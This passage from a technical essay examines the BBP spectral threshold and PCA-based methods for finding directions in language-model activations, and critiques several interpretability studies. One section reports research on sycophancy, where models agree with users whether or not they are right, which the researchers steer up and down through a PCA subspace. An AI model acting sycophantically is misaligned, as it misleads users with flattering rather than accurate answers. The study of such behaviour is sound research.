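In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues applied the law to the attention weights of 11 models. They call their split between outliers and bulk a "diagnostic signal/noise proxy" and say that it does not prove the bulk is noise. Removing every outlier from Mistral-7B's attention weights lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 62.7% to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

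However, their estimate of the edge is too low. For a square matrix, they estimate σ² as half the median squared singular value, which puts the edge at twice that median. In a random square matrix, the true edge is about six times the median. Under their rule, about 31% of a random matrix's singular values would count as outliers, or roughly 1,280 out of 4,096. They found an average of 1,519 outliers in LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices and 1,392 in its value matrices, so most of these are not evidence of learning.

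The low edge does not weaken their evidence about the bulk, because any singular value below it is also below the correct upper edge. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing as many randomly chosen below-threshold singular values as there were outliers cut the MMLU score from 45.8% to 32.9%. The drop was larger in LLaMA-3-8B, where removing 7,013 below-threshold singular values from the value matrices, about 219 of the 1,024 in each layer, cut the score from 66.0% to 25.4%.

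Some of the damage in LLaMA-3-8B might come from small outliers rather than the bulk, since Staats and colleagues found informative values below the lower edge in the value matrices of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. That explanation doesn't work for LLaMA-2-7B, because its attention matrices are square, which makes the law's lower edge zero and leaves no room for values below it. The frozen-layer experiment also leaves open the possibility that the model depends on parts of the bulk that never changed much from their random starting values.

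A large number of true outliers would cause a further problem, because the BBP theorem assumes that they are a negligible share of all directions. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, calculate what happens when a fraction r of the directions have equal strength. In the present notation, the strength at which the group separates from the bulk is approximately

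θ = √c [1 + 1.5(1 + √c)^(2/3) r^(1/3)]

for small r. The cube root makes the increase steep at first. With c = 1, having just 1% of the directions in the group raises the threshold by about half.

### No test of the predicted alignment found

The theorem's most useful prediction for interpretability is how closely a sample direction aligns with the true one. No 2026 study found so far compares that prediction with measurements on a language model's activations.

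In the closest work, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026), Kim, Shin and Park study whether a learned gate that scales down an attention layer's output weakens the component that attention sinks create. They state the threshold correctly and treat it as an idealised reference, since a learned gate changes the noise as well as the signal.

Their measurements used 16 texts of 512 tokens and a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. Before the gate, the leading eigenvector often lay mostly within the space spanned by the sink tokens' attention patterns, far more than expected by chance. After the gate, the overlap was much smaller. But their covariance matrix compares tokens rather than coordinates, so its eigenvectors are patterns across positions in a text. The attention patterns come from the same text, and the study does not estimate a spike strength from which to predict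 the overlap. The results support their account of attention sinks but do not test the alignment formula.

*Latent Object Permanence* (2026) uses the transition only as a "conceptual analog", suggesting that concepts emerge as outliers when models grow. In the theorem, however, a direction of fixed strength becomes detectable when the researcher collects more samples. A wider model raises the dimension d, which makes the same direction harder to detect unless its strength also grows.

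A test like the one Kang and colleagues ran on an image classifier would take fairly little compute on a language model. After removing the massive activations, researchers could estimate one layer's leading directions from several million vectors and treat these estimates as the true directions. They could then run PCA on much smaller samples from separate documents and plot how well the results align with those directions against the sample size n.

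The test could also show whether the ordinary or the generalised threshold fits better. For a direction with close neighbours in a power-law spectrum, the critical sample sizes given by the two thresholds can differ by a factor of hundreds, so a few samples of intermediate size would be enough to distinguish them.

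## What passing or failing the threshold says about a direction

Even if the alignment formula matched a language model's activations perfectly, it would settle only one of four claims that people make about a principal direction:

1. The direction exists in the population, so something would still set it apart if the data were unlimited.
2. PCA can find it from the vectors at hand.
3. It stands for a concept, such as honesty or politeness.
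4. The model uses it, so changing the activations along it changes what the model does.

The BBP threshold marks how strong a direction must be for PCA to find it. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an outlier eigenvalue implies that a true direction exists, because noise alone would not produce one. The lack of an outlier does not rule out a direction, because the direction may be too weak to produce one, and another method might still find it. The theorem involves only variances and sample sizes, so passing or failing the threshold is not evidence about whether a direction represents a concept or whether the network uses it.

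### What labels add

Suppose half of a set of texts express a concept and half do not, and the activation vectors of the two groups have means μ and −μ, with Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every direction. Without the labels, the data follow the spiked model with strength θ = ‖μ‖².

Someone with the labels can flip the sign of every vector in the second group and average all n vectors. With groups of equal size, this gives half the difference between the group means. The result is μ plus noise of variance 1/n in each of d coordinates, so the noise has a squared length of about d/n = c. The alignment with the true direction is therefore

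‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + d/n) = θ/(θ + c).

This expression is positive for any θ above zero, so the labelled average has no threshold. The alignment for PCA is the same expression multiplied by 1 − c/θ², a factor that measures how much alignment PCA loses by not having the labels. The factor is close to 1 for strong directions and reaches zero at θ = √c. For example, with θ = 0.5 and n = 4d, PCA is at its threshold and has a limiting alignment of 0, while the labelled average has an alignment of 0.67.

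The table shows the number of vectors per dimension that each method needs.

| Spike strength θ | Alignment 0.5, labels | Alignment 0.5, PCA | Alignment 0.9, labels | Alignment 0.9, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 210 | 90 | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 18 | 58 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1 |

Labels can mislead too. Any two groups of vectors have different averages, even if the labels are random. With random labels, the squared length of the labelled average would be about c, so only the excess over c is evidence of a real difference. The average also picks up everything else that distinguishes the groups, such as the length or wording of the text. Labels also require someone to think of the concept first, whereas people often use PCA to find concepts they have not thought of.

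Averages over labelled examples can stabilize with relatively little data. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from pairs of prompts, one ending in an answer that matched a target behaviour and the other in an answer that did not. For each of 36 behaviours, the reference vector was the average difference in layer 13 activations over 500 pairs. Averages over random subsets of 100 pairs had cosines above 0.9 with the reference for most behaviours, and with 150 pairs the cosines exceeded 0.95.

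The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates the agreement. Pure noise would give a cosine of about √(100/500) = 0.45 with 100 pairs and 0.55 with 150, but the inflation is small when agreement is high. If the pairs have independent errors, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies an alignment of about 0.76 with the average over unlimited pairs. That is fairly accurate for 100 pairs in 4,096 dimensions. With 100 vectors in that many dimensions, PCA could find only directions with θ above 6.4, even under ideal conditions.

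### Directions with few nonzero coordinates

Sparse PCA instead uses the extra information that the true direction has only m nonzero coordinates out of d. The simplest version, from Johnstone and Lu, computes the sample variance of each coordinate. If a direction of strength θ is spread evenly over m coordinates, it raises the variance of each from 1 to 1 + θ/m. The method keeps the coordinates with the largest sample variances and runs PCA on those alone, which reduces the dimension from d to about m.

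With d = 4,096, n = 16,384 and θ = 0.5, ordinary PCA is again at its threshold. Each coordinate's sample variance fluctuates by about 0.011, and the largest of 4,096 such fluctuations is about 0.045. The increase θ/m exceeds that if m is 11 or less. PCA on 11 correctly chosen coordinates would then have an alignment above 0.99.

Covariance thresholding can handle more coordinates. It shrinks the off-diagonal entries of the sample covariance matrix, sets the small ones to zero, and takes the top eigenvector of the result. It works when m is at most a constant times √n, where the constant depends on θ. In this example √n is 128.

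Feldman, Misiakiewicz and Romanov (2024), in *Sparse PCA*, study a general form of this method when m is a fixed multiple of √n, and find that it has its own sharp threshold. Below a critical strength, the top eigenvector is asymptotically unrelated to the true direction. Above it, the two are partly aligned, and with high probability the method can identify exactly which coordinates are nonzero. With the best thresholding function, the critical strength is always below the BBP threshold but approaches it as the multiple of √n grows.

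In principle, a direction with many more nonzero coordinates is also recoverable. Feldman and colleagues note that an exhaustive search over sets of m coordinates succeeds when m log d is at most of order n. But for d = 4,096 and m = 128, there are about 10²⁴⁶ sets to search. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2015) describes the same gap in terms of the number of samples. About m log d samples are enough in principle, but the known fast methods need about m². For m = 100 and the same d, these are roughly 800 and 10,000 samples, ignoring constants.

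*Computational Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) compares the strength θ required for exact recovery with the strength required by known fast methods, for n proportional to d. Ignoring constants, exact recovery is impossible when θ is below √(m/d), and these methods work only when θ exceeds either m/√d or a constant. With d = 4,096 and m = 16, recovery is possible but apparently computationally infeasible for θ between about 0.06 and 0.25.

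Nobody has proved that fast methods must fail in the apparently hard region. *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013) links sparse PCA to planted clique, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. A fast sparse PCA method that worked in the hard region would also solve cases of planted clique that most researchers believe no fast method can solve. Wein surveys another kind of evidence, proofs that all methods based on low-degree polynomials of the data fail, but warns against overconfidence about what this implies for other methods.

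Sparse PCA helps with activations only if the true direction has few nonzero entries in the network's own coordinates. A concept in the residual stream could easily involve most of the 4,096 coordinates, and assuming sparsity would then do harm. *Minimax bounds for sparse PCA with noisy high-dimensional data* (Birnbaum, Johnstone and colleagues, 2012) compares the worst-case performance of ordinary PCA and two coordinate-selection methods. For dense directions, ordinary PCA converges at the best possible rate, while the coordinate-selection methods don't converge to the true direction at all. For sparse directions, ordinary PCA fails to converge instead.

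Much of this theory also assumes equal background variance. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (2026) drops that assumption and requires only that the top population direction is sparse and clearly separated, for example with a second eigenvalue at most 90% of the first. A 1/j spectrum meets that separation requirement because its second eigenvalue is half its first, but its 51st eigenvalue is only 2% smaller than its 50th.

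### Detecting a direction without finding it

Even with no information about the direction, some tests can detect its presence below the threshold more often than chance. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, calculate the best possible power of tests based on the sample eigenvalues. Power is the probability that a test detects a direction that is really there. If σ² is known, the best power in the limit is

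1 − Φ(z − √(−½ ln(1 − θ²/c))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z sets the false positive rate (1.645 for 5%). A similar formula covers the case where σ² is unknown. The table applies both at a 5% false positive rate.

| θ as a share of √c | Test on the top eigenvalue | Best test, σ² known | Best test, σ² unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 7% |
| 90% | 5% | 23% | 16% |
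| 99% | 5% | 40% | 33% |

Below the threshold, a test on the top eigenvalue is useless, because it gives a positive result equally often with and without a true direction. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the whole set of eigenvalues is in the two cases. It detects small shifts across the spectrum, and its power is close to the best possible. Onatski and colleagues therefore consider the name "impossibility threshold" too pessimistic.

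Reliable detection is still impossible below the threshold if the direction could be anything. *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (Perry, Wein and colleagues, 2018) proves results of this kind using the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the data with a true direction divided by the density without one. If the average of its square over pure-noise data stays bounded as d and n grow, no test can bring both its false positive and false negative rates to zero. In the limit that Onatski and colleagues derive for known σ², this average is 1/√(1 − θ²/c), which is finite below the threshold and grows without bound as θ approaches √c.

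The same limit on detection holds if every coordinate of the direction is known to be +1/√d or −1/√d, but it doesn't always hold if the direction is sparse. Perry and colleagues add that when a direction has known structure, PCA usually doesn't give the most accurate possible estimate of it, even above the threshold.

The likelihood-ratio test would be hard to use on activations. It does not identify which direction is present, and it assumes Gaussian data with equal background variance in all directions. An uneven background would change the spectrum far more than a weak direction would.

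### Paired data and structure that PCA cannot see

Partial least squares is a method for finding directions that two sets of measurements share, such as the activations of two models on the same texts. It computes the covariance between each coordinate in one set and each in the other, then takes the leading singular vectors of the resulting matrix. Noise that is independent between the two sets tends to cancel, while shared variation remains.

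*Spectral Thresholds in Correlated Spiked Models* (Mergny and Zdeborová, 2026) proves that partial least squares also has thresholds of the BBP kind. In some conditions it recovers nothing even though detection is possible in principle. When two models process the same texts, the topic and syntax of each text also affect both sets of activations, so partial least squares would find this shared variation as readily as the concept a researcher wants.

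All the methods so far look for a direction with unusual variance or covariance. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, construct data with two special directions, u and v, where v has neither. The variance along u is larger than the background, while the variance along v equals the background. The scores along the two directions are uncorrelated but not independent. For example, the score along v might tend to be high whenever the score along u is far from zero, whether positive or negative.

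PCA cannot find v from any amount of data, because the population covariance contains no information about v. A nonlinear autoencoder with a single hidden unit can recover both directions. However, it has a larger reconstruction error on new data than a linear autoencoder, which is equivalent to PCA, so anyone choosing between them by reconstruction error would pick the one that misses v.

Conde Mendes and colleagues also analyse approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that many researchers believe performs nearly as well as any fast method can. It begins to recover both directions at the BBP threshold for u, n = d/θ², where θ is the strength of u. It can recover v even though v has no extra variance, because once it has a partial estimate of u, it can use the dependence between the scores to find v.

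### High variance and meaning

Massive activations create a component with very high variance and little meaning. Components can also be hard to interpret in less extreme cases.

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for components related to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each prompt, the user favours a different option from the one the model picks when the user states no opinion. Each prompt ends with "Answer: (A)", where option A is the user's choice in one prompt of the pair and the model's unbiased answer in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations within each pair, centred the differences, ran PCA and kept the first 100 or 150 components.

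Chen and colleagues interpreted the top ten components by multiplying each one by the model's unembedding matrix, which converts activations into scores for the next token. One side of the components gave high scores to words such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "fact", and the other to a mix of words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", and unrelated fragments of computer code. The researchers conclude that the components contain noise as well as information about sycophancy.

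The design makes a mixture likely. With 200 pairs in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, the threshold is θ = 4.5, and a direction twice that strong would have an alignment of only 0.23. Centring also subtracts the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts, which a labelled comparison would use as the sycophancy direction. The components therefore describe how pairs differ from that average, and some of those differences probably come from the questions' subjects.

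Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found that the directions most useful for predicting brain activity differ from those with the most variance. They used three sets of brain recordings from people listening to stories or watching a film:

- electrodes in nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast
- electrodes in people who watched *Cars 2*, which has about 8,000 words
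- brain scans of eight people who listened to spoken stories

They took word representations from five layers of each of several language models and predicted the recordings using k directions. One method, reduced-rank regression, chose the k directions that best predicted the recordings. The other, PCA, used the first k principal components. Reduced-rank regression needed 1–3% of the dimensions to match the predictions from the full representation, and it averaged 20 directions for the podcast. PCA generally needed hundreds.

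Regression has an advantage here because it uses the recordings to choose its directions. But Paris and Finn tested predictions on held-out data, and directions learned from some participants also worked for others, so overfitting doesn't explain the gap. Much of the information that predicts brain activity therefore lies outside the leading components. The language model itself may use different directions from the ones that help predict brain activity.

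### Whether the model uses the direction

Testing whether a model uses a direction requires an intervention. Chen and colleagues multiplied the part of each activation inside their PCA subspace by β² and the rest by β. Raising β made the models more honest and lowering it made them more sycophantic, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between β and the honesty rate. The correlation fell to 0.18 when they kept only the part outside the subspace, and to −0.21 when they kept only the part inside. With only the inside part, some models mostly stopped giving usable answers at high β.

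The subspace clearly affects behaviour, even though some of its components look like noise. But the experiments do not show that sycophancy is the reason. A useful control would apply the same scaling to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and similar variance.

Conversely, models can depend on directions with little variance. OLMo-2-7B lost almost no accuracy on science questions without the ten leading directions in its last layer. Language models can also depend on singular values inside the bulk of their weight matrices.

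Braun built steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the final answer. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. A direction can therefore be stable under resampling and still depend on the prompt format.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason. If adding a vector v₀ at some layer does not change the output, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, at least when the steering is weak enough for effects to add up. We then cannot determine from behaviour which one represents the concept.

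The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, such as formality and politeness, and 50 prompt pairs per trait. They compared the labelled difference of means with the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but texts steered with one vector differed in trait score from texts steered with the other by less than 0.27 standard deviations in every case.

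Similar scores could also mean that neither vector had much effect. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the vectors was −0.54, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. If one made the text more positive, the other should have made it more negative, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The comparison gives the difference between the two vectors' effects but not how far either moved the scores from an unsteered baseline.

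Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of next-token scores also conflict with the claim that the vectors are equivalent. They added a random orthogonal vector of equal length to each steering vector. This moved the scores 85–105% as far as the original steering had in Qwen, and 54–84% as far in Llama. Adding a vector with no effect on the output would not have moved the scores.

The estimate that most directions have no effect comes from the covariance of activations from 200 prompts. A covariance matrix from 200 centred vectors has a rank of at most 199, so most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would appear empty whatever its activations were. Low variance also doesn't show that a direction has no effect on the output. The theoretical point still holds wherever such directions exist, but the experiments don't establish how common they are.

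### The case for using the threshold anyway

The threshold is a minimum requirement for claims that come from unlabelled data. A researcher should not claim to have discovered a direction with PCA if PCA could not find it even under ideal conditions. The threshold is easy to compute, since it needs only d, n and an estimate of σ². For real activations it is usually too lenient, because correlated tokens reduce the effective sample size and unequal background variances raise the requirement for any direction stronger than the whole background.

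Researchers can also do this calculation before collecting data. With 200 pairs in 4,096 dimensions, a direction needs θ of about 22 to reach an alignment of 0.5. That requirement is high enough to cast doubt on interpretations of individual components from so few pairs.

### The case against, and how far it goes

The main objection is that activations contain no noise in the sense the model requires. The supposed noise is topic, syntax and style, any of which could be the signal in another study. Venkatesh and Kurapath include Gaussian "measurement noise" of equal variance in their model of activations, although nothing in a network corresponds to it. On this view, σ² and the bulk edge have no natural meaning, and a direction below the threshold is only less variable than others the researcher has chosen to ignore.

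This is a good objection to the word "noise", but the texts are still chosen at random, so there is still sampling error. In a sample of 400 texts, the formal ones might by chance be about chemistry more often than the informal ones, and PCA would then tilt its formality direction towards chemistry. The arrowhead derivation describes this kind of error, since chance covariances arise whether the other directions encode syntax or nothing meaningful.

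The objection is stronger against the specific value √c. In a power-law spectrum, the required sample size can be hundreds of times what the ordinary threshold implies. The ordinary threshold can also be too strict. In Bai and Yao's simulation, a direction with variance 2 produced outliers in a gap between background variances of 1 and 4, although the average background variance was 5. Anyone comparing the direction with that average would have wrongly dismissed it. Massive activations can cause the same mistake by inflating σ².

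Splitting the documents into two halves measures reproducibility directly, without needing σ², but it requires existing data. If the halves disagree, the split alone does not show whether the study needs ten times as many texts or a thousand times as many.

The formula n > d/θ² gives a rough lower limit on the sample size n for directions that stand above the whole background, provided the estimate of σ² excludes massive activations. If a candidate component fails the threshold, the researcher should collect more texts or find labels before deciding whether the direction exists.
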